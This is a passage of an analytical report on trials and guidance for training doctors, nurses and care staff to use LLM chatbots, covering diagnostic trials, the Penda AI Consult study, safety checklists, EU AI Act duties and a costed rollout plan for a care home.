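Hospitals could also change the tool instead of training the doctor. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to work through a case with the clinician. Clinicians who used it scored higher than those with conventional resources, who averaged 75 percent, and not significantly lower than the AI alone, which scored 90 percent. Goh and colleagues had proposed a similar approach, building ready-made prompts into the software. If this works reliably, prompt-writing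 courses will become less important, though doctors will still have to judge the answers.

### Trained doctors in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore got a very different result with doctors who had taken a course first. Their trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. LUMS, Qazi's university, reports that all the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI tools, including how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o. The doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

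The two trials seem to offer a simple estimate of what training adds:

effect of training = benefit of AI to trained doctors − benefit of AI to untrained doctors

The difference of 27.5 − 2 = 25.5 points would be a very large gain from 20 hours of training, but it can't be attributed to the training alone because the trained and untrained doctors differed in almost every other way too.

| | Goh and colleagues | The Lahore trial |
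|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 in the United States | 58 in Pakistan |
| AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Training before the trial | No course | 20 hours, for both groups |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with AI | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Score without AI | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| AI alone | 92% (median) | 11.5 points above the doctors with AI |

The scores also suggest that training was not the main reason for the difference. With AI, the trained doctors in Pakistan did no better than the untrained doctors in the United States. The trials differ mostly in how the doctors scored without AI. The control group scored 43 in Pakistan and 74 in the United States, perhaps because the Pakistani group faced harder cases or stricter marking, or had less experience with this kind of exercise. Whatever the reason, an AI that can do much of the task will add more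 to the lower score.

Both groups in Lahore took the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors benefit from GPT-4o, but not whether they needed the training to do so. A trial with four groups could settle this by randomly assigning both the course and access to GPT-4o.

In a much larger study, *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, doctors from many countries took a test of clinical decisions, then a 90-minute online course, then a similar test on which they could use GPT-4. Their scores rose, but access to GPT-4 alone might have raised them. The study needed a second group that used GPT-4 without taking the course.

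### What trained doctors did with wrong advice

In both trials, the AI alone outscored the doctors who used it, so more trust in its answers might have raised their scores. A companion trial from Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong answers. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered prompting and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

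The doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The diagnosis they ranked most likely was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent of cases with planted errors.

These averages understate the harm, because both groups had good advice in the other three cases. If the whole loss came from the cases with errors, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably greater among those who did.

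The course therefore did not protect these doctors from bad advice. It may have reduced the damage, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether half-wrong advice is worse than none.

The trial shows why a hospital shouldn't simply try to raise doctors' trust in AI. Chance decided which doctors received the errors, so the two groups probably trusted ChatGPT about equally at the start. That trust helped the doctors who didn't receive the errors and hurt those who did.

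According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA reports that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also tends to beat people and AI together. On that view, a doctor who overrides the AI usually makes things worse. AI does outperform doctors on some tasks. In a study of 76 emergency cases that epocrates summarises, a model working alone found the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, in 67.1 percent of cases at triage, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 percent for experienced doctors.

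Even when an AI is more accurate than a doctor on average, always deferring to it may not be the best policy. Suppose they disagree in 30 of 100 cases. The AI is right in 18 of these, the doctor in nine, and neither in three. Always deferring gives nine more correct diagnoses than never deferring. If the doctor can recognise six of the nine cases in which she is right, and overrides the AI only in those, she gets another six right. Calibrated trust gives this benefit only if she has some way to recognise those cases, since overriding at random would give fewer correct diagnoses on average than always deferring.

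The first Lahore trial gives some reason to think that doctors can do this. LUMS reports that doctors outscored the AI in 31 percent of cases, which involved warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of these higher scores must have been due to luck, because scores vary from case to case. Still, a course could teach doctors to look for warning signs.

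In a later trial, the same team tested a way to help doctors recognise doubtful advice as they read it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers produced by averaging the judgements of three LLMs from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

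Both groups had taken a course, so the warnings added to any benefit from it. In the eight-dimension model, the warnings are a change to the human-computer interface, which may be easier to maintain than a lesson that staff forget. But the warnings also supplied new information, so a doctor who followed the traffic light without thinking would also have improved, by trusting three other LLMs instead of the first.

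The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other LLMs to detect. An error that ChatGPT makes on its own could come from a gap in the medical literature, and other LLMs trained on that literature might make the same error. The system would then show a green light beside a wrong answer. Before relying on such a system, a hospital should test it on real errors from its own records.

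### Coaching in Nairobi's clinics

The doctors in these trials worked on written cases. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI assistant in ordinary patient visits. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave 57 clinicians the assistant, AI Consult, while 49 colleagues in the same clinics worked without it.

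AI Consult is part of the electronic record and, unlike an open chatbot, doesn't require the clinician to write a prompt. When she finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read, and a red alert opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians had to request advice from Penda's previous version, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits.

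Clinicians received training before the launch, but Penda did little else to encourage them during the first month. Penda then found that clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. The final alert was still red in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same as in the control group, where the software ran silently and clinicians could not see the alerts.

In March, Penda began to support the clinicians more actively. It chose a respected colleague in each clinic as a local champion, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved someone's care. Clinicians received personal coaching and learned what share of their visits ended in red and how they ranked among their peers. Coaches also asked them to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have left for the pharmacy to collect the wrong drug. The share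 of visits that ended in red fell to 20 percent but stayed at about 40 percent in the control group.

Korom and colleagues then asked 108 doctors to look for errors in the notes of 5,666 visits, without telling them who had used AI Consult. After the coaching began, the tool appeared to have a larger effect on everything except the choice of tests.

| Type of error | Fewer errors with AI Consult, first month | Fewer errors with AI Consult, after coaching began |
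|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for coaching, but it is only suggestive. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were statistically significant only in the later period, which does not show that the two periods differed significantly. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives p-values of about 0.2 for the change in diagnosis between periods and 0.07 for treatment. Only the improvement in history-taking passes the usual significance threshold, and it does so narrowly.

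The software also changed during the first month. Staff who watched clinicians found that the advice often arrived too late, because the LLM was handling requests from many visits at once. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds, and the team removed requests for tests that the clinics didn't have. Clinicians also had a month of practice, which might have improved their use of the tool even without coaching. Penda could have separated these causes by fixing the software first and then starting the coaching in a few clinics at a time.

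The unresolved alerts better support the claim that people had been ignoring sound advice. But Penda was ranking its clinicians on this number, so they had a reason to write whatever would turn the alert green. Notes became longer in the group with AI Consult, reaching about 600 characters by the end, versus 490 in the other group. The doctors who looked for errors saw only the notes, so a clinician who had always asked about allergies would seem to have improved just by starting to write down the answer.

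Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern, that clinicians may have been learning to write notes that LLMs rate highly. The measured reduction in treatment errors was about 20 percent when LLMs judged the visits and 12.7 percent when doctors did.

The clinicians may also have been learning medicine. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with AI Consult, but not in the control group. If this reflects better decisions and not just fuller notes, the tool was also training clinicians by flagging each mistake as it occurred. Removing the tool for a few weeks and checking whether the improvement lasted would help show how much they had learned.

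### Error rates and patients' health

Errors remained common despite the relative reduction. The published figures imply that, after the coaching began, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 50 percent. The doctors who reviewed the notes still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with AI Consult. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, so the absolute rates are less certain than the direction of the difference.

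Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. Penda has over 1,000 visits a day, so an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about 57 hours of clinicians' work each day. A clinic with a full waiting room might have to hire someone or see fewer patients. Penda's clinicians seem to have thought the tool worthwhile. All 36 who answered a survey said it improved their care, but 21 others with access did not answer.

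In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients seen with AI Consult said they had not improved, compared with 4.3 percent of those seen without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients gave an answer. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but they included the death of a baby with low oxygen, for whom AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when the alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

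OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, paid for the study and helped to analyse it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial led by the University of Birmingham, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from what had happened to each patient. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others.

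After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, so the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment. The researchers concluded that the tool was safe but had not reduced treatment failure, and that any benefit was probably modest.

University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians' notes and recommendations improved. Both results can be true because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. A trial would need roughly 28,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 16 percent reduction in failures, which would be in line with the earlier drop in diagnostic errors.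 This trial had fewer than 5,000 in each group.

Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who would have sent a child home if the tool had not prompted her. She instead referred him to a specialist, who started treatment, and he may need surgery. Still, fewer documented errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. The Penda trial randomly assigned access to the tool but not coaching, so it leaves open whether coaching improves health.

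### Members of the public

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 British adults, who, unlike clinicians, may not know which facts matter. Each person had to imagine having certain symptoms, work out what might be wrong and decide whether to treat it at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three LLMs or whatever method they would normally use, such as a search engine.

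The LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and were no better than the control group at naming a condition or choosing what to do. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't recognise the right suggestion among the several they received.

The doctors in the trials with written cases had an easier task, because someone had already collected and organized the facts. The Oxford result suggests that such trials, and tests of an LLM alone, are weak evidence of how well a worried person will manage with a chatbot at home. The three LLMs were older than today's, and a current chatbot may be better at asking about symptoms the person hasn't mentioned. Only a new trial with people could show how much this helps.

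The Oxford study did not test whether teaching would help, and the Seattle workshop for residents collected only participants' own ratings. People could practise describing symptoms, but a chatbot that asks about specific symptoms, such as a stiff neck, would also help those who never attend a lesson.

### Nurses' training and change fatigue

Most trials of AI assistance for staff have involved doctors or clinical officers. Research on nurses consists mainly of surveys and interviews, which can show what nurses think they need but not whether it would work.

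Many staff have had no AI training. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Change Fatigue and Attitudes Toward AI in County‐Level Nurses*, surveyed 460 nurses at a Chinese hospital, of whom 58 (12.6 percent) had taken part in any. The study also measured change fatigue, the exhaustion that comes from constantly adapting to reforms and new systems, and the nurses averaged 29 out of 42. Those with higher scores tended to rate their own knowledge of AI lower (r = −0.60) and to have less favourable attitudes to it (r = −0.56).

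These correlations are strong, but the differences in attitude were small. On a scale from 15 to 75, where 45 is neutral, every nurse scored between 38 and 51, so almost none of them were enthusiastic about AI or firmly against it. A nurse whose change fatigue was 7 points higher than a colleague's would typically score about 1.4 points lower on attitude.

Yu and colleagues argue that change fatigue leaves nurses with less energy to learn about AI, which makes them warier of it. They recommend slower change and more training. They surveyed nurses only once, so the influence could also run the other way. Nurses who find new technology difficult may be more tired by each reform. The paper also gives two different figures, 37.7 and 49.8 percent, for the share of the link between fatigue and attitude that knowledge of AI accounts for.

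The idea still matters for anyone planning a course, because a course adds to the demands on staff. A ward that has just changed its record system may get little from four hours of AI training in the same month, particularly if nurses attend after a night shift. This can be classed as a problem of internal organisation in the eight-dimension model, but a team using a checklist for a single chatbot could easily miss it, because noticing it requires looking at everything else the hospital is asking of its nurses.

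Interviews suggest that nurses have reasons for caution besides tiredness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, reviewed 13 studies with 234 nurses in six countries. Nurses worried that the tools would be wrong, that AI would take over parts of their job and that nobody could say who was responsible for an error. Whether these worries stopped them from using the tools depended partly on how ready their organisation was, including its training and rules. Readiness would be expected among the results because the model Wang and colleagues used to sort their findings already includes it, but it also came up in the nurses' own accounts before the researchers applied the model.

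The review also cites two studies in which generative AI cut the time for tasks such as drafting handover notes by about 40 percent. Staff could use the time saved for training. If a nurse spends 30 minutes a shift on drafting, she would save 12 minutes a shift, or an hour over five shifts. But she would need some of that hour to check the drafts, and she would have no time for training if her manager had already cut staffing by an hour to match.

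Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, interviewed 17 nurses who already knew or used LLMs. The nurses were willing to use LLMs for standard, low-risk work such as documentation, but did not want them to replace clinical judgement. Selecting nurses familiar with LLMs probably left out the most reluctant ones. Li and colleagues recommend training at different levels, clear limits on use and clear rules on who is accountable. A course can teach nurses to spot a doubtful dose, but it can cover whether they will be blamed for following or ignoring the chatbot only after their employer has decided.

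## Planning a chatbot rollout with these models

Before an employer trains anyone to use a chatbot, it has to decide who is responsible for the chatbot's mistakes, who will keep the content current, who may switch the chatbot off and what result would justify keeping it. Several groups have turned sociotechnical thinking into guides and checklists that prompt these decisions. These groups have mostly asked experts and staff whether the items seem relevant, which is much easier than finding out whether organisations that use the tools get better results.

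### The SAFER guides

The SAFER guides came from Singh, Ash and Sittig's plan to turn the eight dimensions into self-assessments. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, publishes eight guides. Seven contain a total of 88 recommendations on topics such as ordering, test results and computer failures. The eighth collects the 16 most important ones.

ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), whose main authors include Sittig and Singh, is the guide that deals most directly with people. A team of managers, clinicians and technicians rates 16 practices on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", depending on how much of the accompanying advice the organisation follows. Each practice has a worksheet that gives the reason for it and a rating of the evidence, with space to record follow-up actions and the person responsible.

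The practices come under three headings (structures, processes and monitoring), so the eight dimensions are easier to see in the details than in the layout. One worksheet, for example, recommends a plan that names who monitors hardware and software, clinical content, usability, training and communication.

For training, the authors recommend trainers with both technical and clinical skills, courses tailored to each job, and protected time to attend. Staff should get access to the live system only after they pass a test on tasks from their own work, such as recording that a patient has received a drug. A test is a better standard than attendance because someone can sit through a course without learning the task.

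The worksheets rate the evidence as "medium" for testing staff before they get access. Tailored training is rated "required", which means that a federal rule or something similar requires it, not that the evidence for it is stronger.

The authors based the guides on expert consensus and research available in 2024, and practising clinicians and technologists reviewed them. The evidence ratings apply to individual practices, so even strong evidence that training prevents errors would not show that completing a worksheet improves a hospital's training. Hospitals also rate themselves, and a manager who wants a good score can count a course that few night staff attended. Researchers could test whether the guides help by asking a random half of a group of hospitals to complete them, then comparing medication errors in the two halves a year later.

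### Sittig and Singh's recommendations for AI

Sittig and Singh applied the same approach to AI in a short commentary. UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA* (2024) lists their main recommendations: local testing, an oversight committee, training for clinicians, regular evaluation and a way to turn the system off. A new practice on AI in the SAFER guide gives much the same advice in more detail. Sittig and Singh wrote both the commentary and the guide, so the overlap is not independent support for the advice.

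Local testing means trying the AI on the organisation's own data before routine use and again at intervals. Performance can change when the supplier updates the software or the hospital starts treating different patients. A hospital could test a chatbot with the same set of real questions each time, so that a lower score reflects a change in the chatbot or its documents rather than harder questions. It should not share the questions with the supplier, who could tune the product to them. The SAFER guidance also advises organisations to carry out clinical evaluations or wait for them to appear in good medical journals. By the time a journal publishes an evaluation of an LLM, the supplier may have replaced the model, so a hospital still needs its own test.

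The committee reviews requests for new AI tools and monitors the ones in use. SAFER suggests adding people with AI expertise to a committee that already oversees electronic records. The committee should keep an inventory of AI tools that records each one's version, purpose, authorised users and last review. When a supplier announces a change to a model, the committee can look up which wards it affects. But Woods and Pestotnik found that central control can delay repairs, so the committee should let a ward correct an outdated document without waiting for the next meeting.

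The SAFER guide recommends that clinicians learn the risks of an AI tool and sign a form confirming that they understand them before they get access. A signature shows that a nurse received a warning, but not that she can recognise a wrong dose. It could also make it easier for her employer to blame her for an error she could not have caught. The guide requires a test on real tasks for electronic records, and such a test would be more useful than a signed form for AI too.

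Once the AI is in use, the organisation logs each use, including the version, the input, the output and the responsible clinician. Staff check the AI regularly for bias and falling performance, and a person approves any recommendation before it goes to a patient. Everyone in the IT department should have written instructions and the authority to turn the AI off at any hour. The organisation also needs a procedure for working without it, because nurses who have used a chatbot for a year may no longer remember where the protocols are.

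According to UTHealth Houston, Sittig and Singh drew on expert opinion, earlier research and their experience with health IT safety. Their recommendations are therefore informed advice rather than tested rules. Some need little testing. For example, a hospital that can quickly switch off a dangerous tool is clearly safer than one that can't. The benefits of the committee and the signed form are less certain.

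### Checklists for AI developers, addiction clinics and home care

The SAFER guides mostly concern record systems already in use. In *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, Owoyemi, Osuchukwu and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist that covers an AI tool from the first plans to its introduction. They drew their questions from 20 published studies and their own research on an AI system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then used a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate items separately, then rate a revised list after seeing the group's results. Of the 65 experts they recruited, 35 completed the first round.

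The researchers say they cut the list from 45 questions to 35, though their published table has 36. The team building or buying the tool answers each question with "yes", "no" or "partially done". The questions include whether the team has identified likely resistance, tested the tool with users, planned for changes in the data and prepared training. Owoyemi and colleagues suggest that buyers also use the checklist to examine suppliers' products, which is how a care home would most likely use it.

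The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All but one of the original 45 questions got a "relevant" rating from at least 80 percent of them, so the ratings did little to identify the most important questions. Panel members also needed an advanced degree, which would have excluded most care workers. Owoyemi and colleagues did not test whether projects that used the checklist went better.

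A team that has made only a few slides can also truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it has prepared training. One panel member suggested asking whether a policy document is complete, rather than whether the team has considered writing one. This would help, though it wouldn't establish whether the document is good.

In *From Innovation to Impact*, Markatou, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026) discuss how LLMs could help opioid treatment programmes in New York State, whose patients have often experienced stigma in health care and often have good reason to distrust health services. Their CREATE framework (culture, respect, education, advancement, trust and expertise) is a guide to involving patients, staff and others in such a project. They adapted it from earlier work on engaging people who use drugs in clinical research. They consider the eight-dimension model suitable for describing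 an LLM and its setting.

Under "culture" in CREATE, the project team learns how a clinic works before changing anything. "Respect" includes sharing decisions with patients and staff and avoiding stigmatising language, and "trust" depends partly on protecting privacy. The eight-dimension model has no separate dimension for trust, so a team could use CREATE as a reminder to ask patients what would make them unwilling to talk to a chatbot.

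Markatou and colleagues also rank possible uses by risk. When someone first phones a programme, an LLM could summarise a few basic facts, and an error would rarely affect treatment. Later, counsellors must complete a long form about the person's drug use, trauma, family and legal history within 30 days of admission. If an LLM used this information to draft a treatment plan, a mistake or a leak could do much more harm. A clinic could therefore start with phone summaries and move on to riskier tasks only if those worked well.

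The researchers say that patient assessment must be error-free, but no LLM or counsellor can guarantee this, so it isn't a practical standard. A clinic needs to decide what error rate it would accept and compare the LLM's drafts with those of its counsellors. The researchers' proposed trial is more useful. It would compare LLM-supported care with standard care, using urine tests for opioids as the outcome. They leave whether CREATE itself works to future research.

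FETCH, an Australian framework for home aged care, is closer to the daily work of care workers. *A Framework for Enabling Technology Supported Aged Care at Home* (Batchelor, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes it. FETCH is meant for organisations whose staff often work alone in clients' homes, with no technician nearby, and it covers digital technology, including AI. The research included surveys of 631 clients and 267 staff of Silverchain, a large home care provider, interviews with 18 staff and a review of 40 publications. Twelve staff discussed the findings in a workshop, and one Silverchain team used a draft to plan a real rollout.

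The FETCH checklist starts with the problem to be solved, and Batchelor and colleagues point out that technology may not be the best solution. The planner then lists the risks of introducing the technology and of not introducing it, and writes down what success would look like for clients, frontline staff and managers. Defining success in advance makes it harder to pick a measure later because its results were good. The rest of the checklist covers advantages, obstacles and strategies under seven themes, including training and technical support.

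Batchelor and colleagues recommend several short training sessions instead of one long one, paid time to try out the technology, and a limit on how long a worker struggles with a fault before calling for help. They also suggest piloting with people who already have good digital skills. This may make the pilot run smoothly, but the results will probably overestimate how many other staff will use the tool. It would be better to include some reluctant workers too.

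The Silverchain team commented on the draft's format, content and ease of use. This shows that people can use the framework to write a plan, but not that the plan leads to a better rollout. Testing that would require a comparison with teams that planned without the framework. All the staff and clients in the research came from one provider, which helped to write the framework.

### What accreditors and EU law require

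The main American guidance on AI training and oversight in health care is voluntary. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits health care organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with care providers, technology companies and patient groups. It recommends that staff be trained for their role and for the specific AI tool, and that they know where to find the tool's documentation and the organisation's rules. It also recommends that someone with technical expertise lead the use of AI and that the organisation's board receive regular updates.

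Organisations should check higher-risk tools more often. For example, a tool that informs clinical decisions needs more frequent checks than one that helps with paperwork. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance also encourages organisations to use their existing quality and safety committees where possible. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

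In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certificate. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it covers an organisation's governance, data management, monitoring, training and efforts to reduce bias, but not the AI products themselves. A certified hospital could therefore still buy a poor chatbot, though it should be more likely to notice the problem. It is unclear whether a care home could apply, because Healthcare Innovation describes a programme for hospitals and health systems, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any health care organisation may apply.

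Article 4 of the EU AI Act previously required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The duty applies to companies that supply AI and to "deployers", the organisations that use it, so it covers a care home that gives its staff a chatbot. The home has to consider what its staff already know and whom the AI will affect. It doesn't have to guarantee that any worker reaches a particular level, so a sensible course could meet the duty even if some staff failed a test at the end.

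Article 26 sets further duties for deployers of high-risk AI. They must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 regulation postponed these duties without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage of patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, including some medical devices.

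A chatbot that only looks up a care home's own procedures probably isn't high-risk, but one that recommends treatment for a particular resident could count as a medical device. A home should therefore get the supplier to state the chatbot's intended use in writing and make sure staff use it only for that purpose.

### A plan for a care home with 80 staff

Suppose a care home with 80 staff wants a chatbot to answer questions about its procedures, such as what to do after a fall or how to report a missing resident. It would search the home's approved documents, and an LLM would write the answer. It would not advise on individual residents. The plan below takes one question from each of the eight dimensions. The numbers are invented starting points that a real home should adjust.

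| Dimension | Question | Action | Measure | Pause or stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Does it work wherever staff need it, including at night? | Test it on work phones in every room and keep printed emergency procedures | Share of queries that get a reply within ten seconds | More than 5% of queries fail in a week |
| Clinical content | Is every procedure current? | Give each document a date and a named owner | Wrong answers in a monthly check of 50 | Three or more are wrong, or any one could cause serious harm |
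| Human-computer interface | Can a tired worker find and check the answer? | Show the source and date, and test with ten workers, including some who read in a second language | Number who find the right step without help | Fewer than eight succeed after two rounds of changes |
| People | Do staff know when not to rely on it? | Give two hours of paid training, with practice on right and wrong answers | Share of wrong answers they reject and right answers they accept | Staff still accept over a fifth of wrong answers after a repeat session |
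| Workflow and communication | Is it quicker than what staff do now, and do they still call a nurse when they should? | Time 30 real questions before launch and agree when staff must call a nurse | Minutes saved per query and delayed calls to a nurse | It saves under a minute, or a worker consults it in an emergency instead of calling for help |
| Internal organisation | Who has the time to maintain it and the authority to turn it off? | Put three hours of upkeep a week on the rota and let every shift leader turn it off | Upkeep hours worked | Nobody does the upkeep for four weeks |
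| External rules | Do privacy or medical device rules limit its use? | Get the supplier's terms in writing and ban residents' names from queries | Queries that contain personal details | The supplier uses residents' data without permission, or a regulator objects |
| Measurement and monitoring | Is it worth keeping? | Record errors in following procedures for three months before launch | Queries per day, staff who use it each week, and errors | After six months, use is below 13 queries a day and errors have not fallen |

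The rule about three wrong answers balances the risk of missing a bad chatbot against the risk of pausing a good one. If the true error rate is 10 percent, a check of 50 answers will find at least three errors about 89 percent of the time. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance of finding that many is about 1 percent. At three minutes per answer, the check takes about two and a half hours, which fits within the roughly 13 hours of monthly upkeep. But 50 answers are too few to detect rare errors reliably, so staff also need an easy way to report any answer that looks wrong.

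For the training measure, the home could use the same kind of ten-answer test that would suit the Seattle retirement community, but with its own procedures instead of the event calendar. The test would take about 15 minutes of the two hours.

The rows also affect one another. For example, if the home moves its documents to a new system, the chatbot could lose its source, as ChatAI did. The person responsible for content therefore needs advance notice of software changes.

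The manager should also write down which condition she thinks the home is most likely to fail to meet, and why. If she expects the upkeep to lapse in August because the person responsible for it will be on holiday, she can train a deputy in July. If something different goes wrong, she will know that her analysis missed it.

### How many queries the chatbot needs to answer

The home can estimate in advance how much staff would have to use the chatbot to save time overall:

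training = 80 staff × 2 hours = 160 hours

content upkeep = 3 hours × 52 weeks = 156 hours

total = 160 + 156 = 316 hours

queries to break even = 316 hours × 60 ÷ 2 minutes saved per query = 9,480

This is about 26 queries a day. If half the staff work on any given day, each would have to ask roughly two questions every three shifts. Experienced workers who know the procedures may never ask that many, though new or temporary staff might ask more.

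The result depends heavily on the assumption that each query saves two minutes. If it saves only one, because staff could previously get a quick answer from a colleague, the home would need 18,960 queries in the first year, or 52 a day. The plan therefore includes timing 30 real questions before launch, which takes an afternoon or two and could show that the chatbot isn't worth buying.

After six months, the manager should use a lower threshold to decide whether to keep the chatbot. Dropping it won't recover the 160 hours spent on training, so only the continuing work matters. Upkeep takes three hours a week, which equals the time saved by 90 queries at two minutes each, or about 13 queries a day. A chatbot that gets 18 queries a day would be a disappointing purchase but could still be worth keeping if the supplier's fee is small.

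The saved minutes are also spread over dozens of workers, a few at a time, while the upkeep requires one person to be free for three hours. The manager therefore can't assume that the savings will cover the upkeep, and has to put those hours on the rota and pay for them.

The calculation leaves out the effect on residents, which could matter more than the time saved. A chatbot that helps a new worker respond correctly to a serious fall may be worthwhile even at five queries a day, while one wrong answer about choking could outweigh years of saved time. The home should decide before launch whether it is buying the chatbot for speed or for safety, because low use matters much less if the goal is safety.

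### The burden on small providers

Checklists take staff time away from care, and small providers have the least time to spare. If three people spent 15 minutes on each of the 88 SAFER recommendations, the assessment would take 66 hours of staff time. One expert on Owoyemi's panel wanted to "cut the questions in half", and another warned that people skim long checklists without thinking about their answers. EU lawmakers cited the burden on smaller firms as one reason for weakening the literacy duty.

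The Joint Commission considered specifying who should sit on an AI committee but decided against it. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that in some places the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and takes blood samples. His colleague Ken Grubbs said the certificate sets out principles and each organisation decides how to meet them. This is sensible for committees, but some tasks are necessary in organisations of any size.

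Content upkeep is an example, because a home with 20 staff may have as many procedures as one with 80. The smaller home needs 40 hours of training but the same 156 hours of upkeep, so it would break even at 5,880 queries, or about 16 a day. Each worker would have to use the chatbot about two and a half times as often as in the larger home, and shortening the checklist would not change this.

For small organisations, the SAFER worksheet on AI says only "Wait for better evidence" where the other worksheets list people to consult. This is good advice for a home that can't spare three hours a week, but staff may use general-purpose chatbots on their own phones in the meantime. According to Healthcare Innovation, the Joint Commission's chief executive says over 80 percent of physicians use AI at work. Care workers may use it less, but a home that waits still needs a clear rule about what staff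 may ask and which details they must never type in.

Small homes could also share the work. If five homes, each with 20 staff, used the same procedures and split the upkeep equally, each would need only about six queries a day to break even. The actual saving would be smaller, since each home would still have to check local details such as phone numbers and fire exits.

The complaint about paperwork is strongest when nothing depends on the answers, as when a form has a question about staff training and a manager just ticks "yes" and files it. But if the plan requires a pause when staff accept too many of the chatbot's wrong answers, someone has to test the staff and act on the result. A small home can shorten any of these checklists by removing each question whose answer would not change what the home does. This might leave three or four questions for a chatbot that only explains laundry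 and the laundry-room rules, while a chatbot that covers falls and choking needs all eight rows of the plan.

Someone also needs to enforce the conditions for stopping. A manager who argued for the chatbot will be tempted to give it another month after a bad result, so the home should name a different person, such as the senior nurse, to decide whether to stop. The home should record the conditions before it signs the contract, and the contract should let it leave early without paying for the rest of the year.
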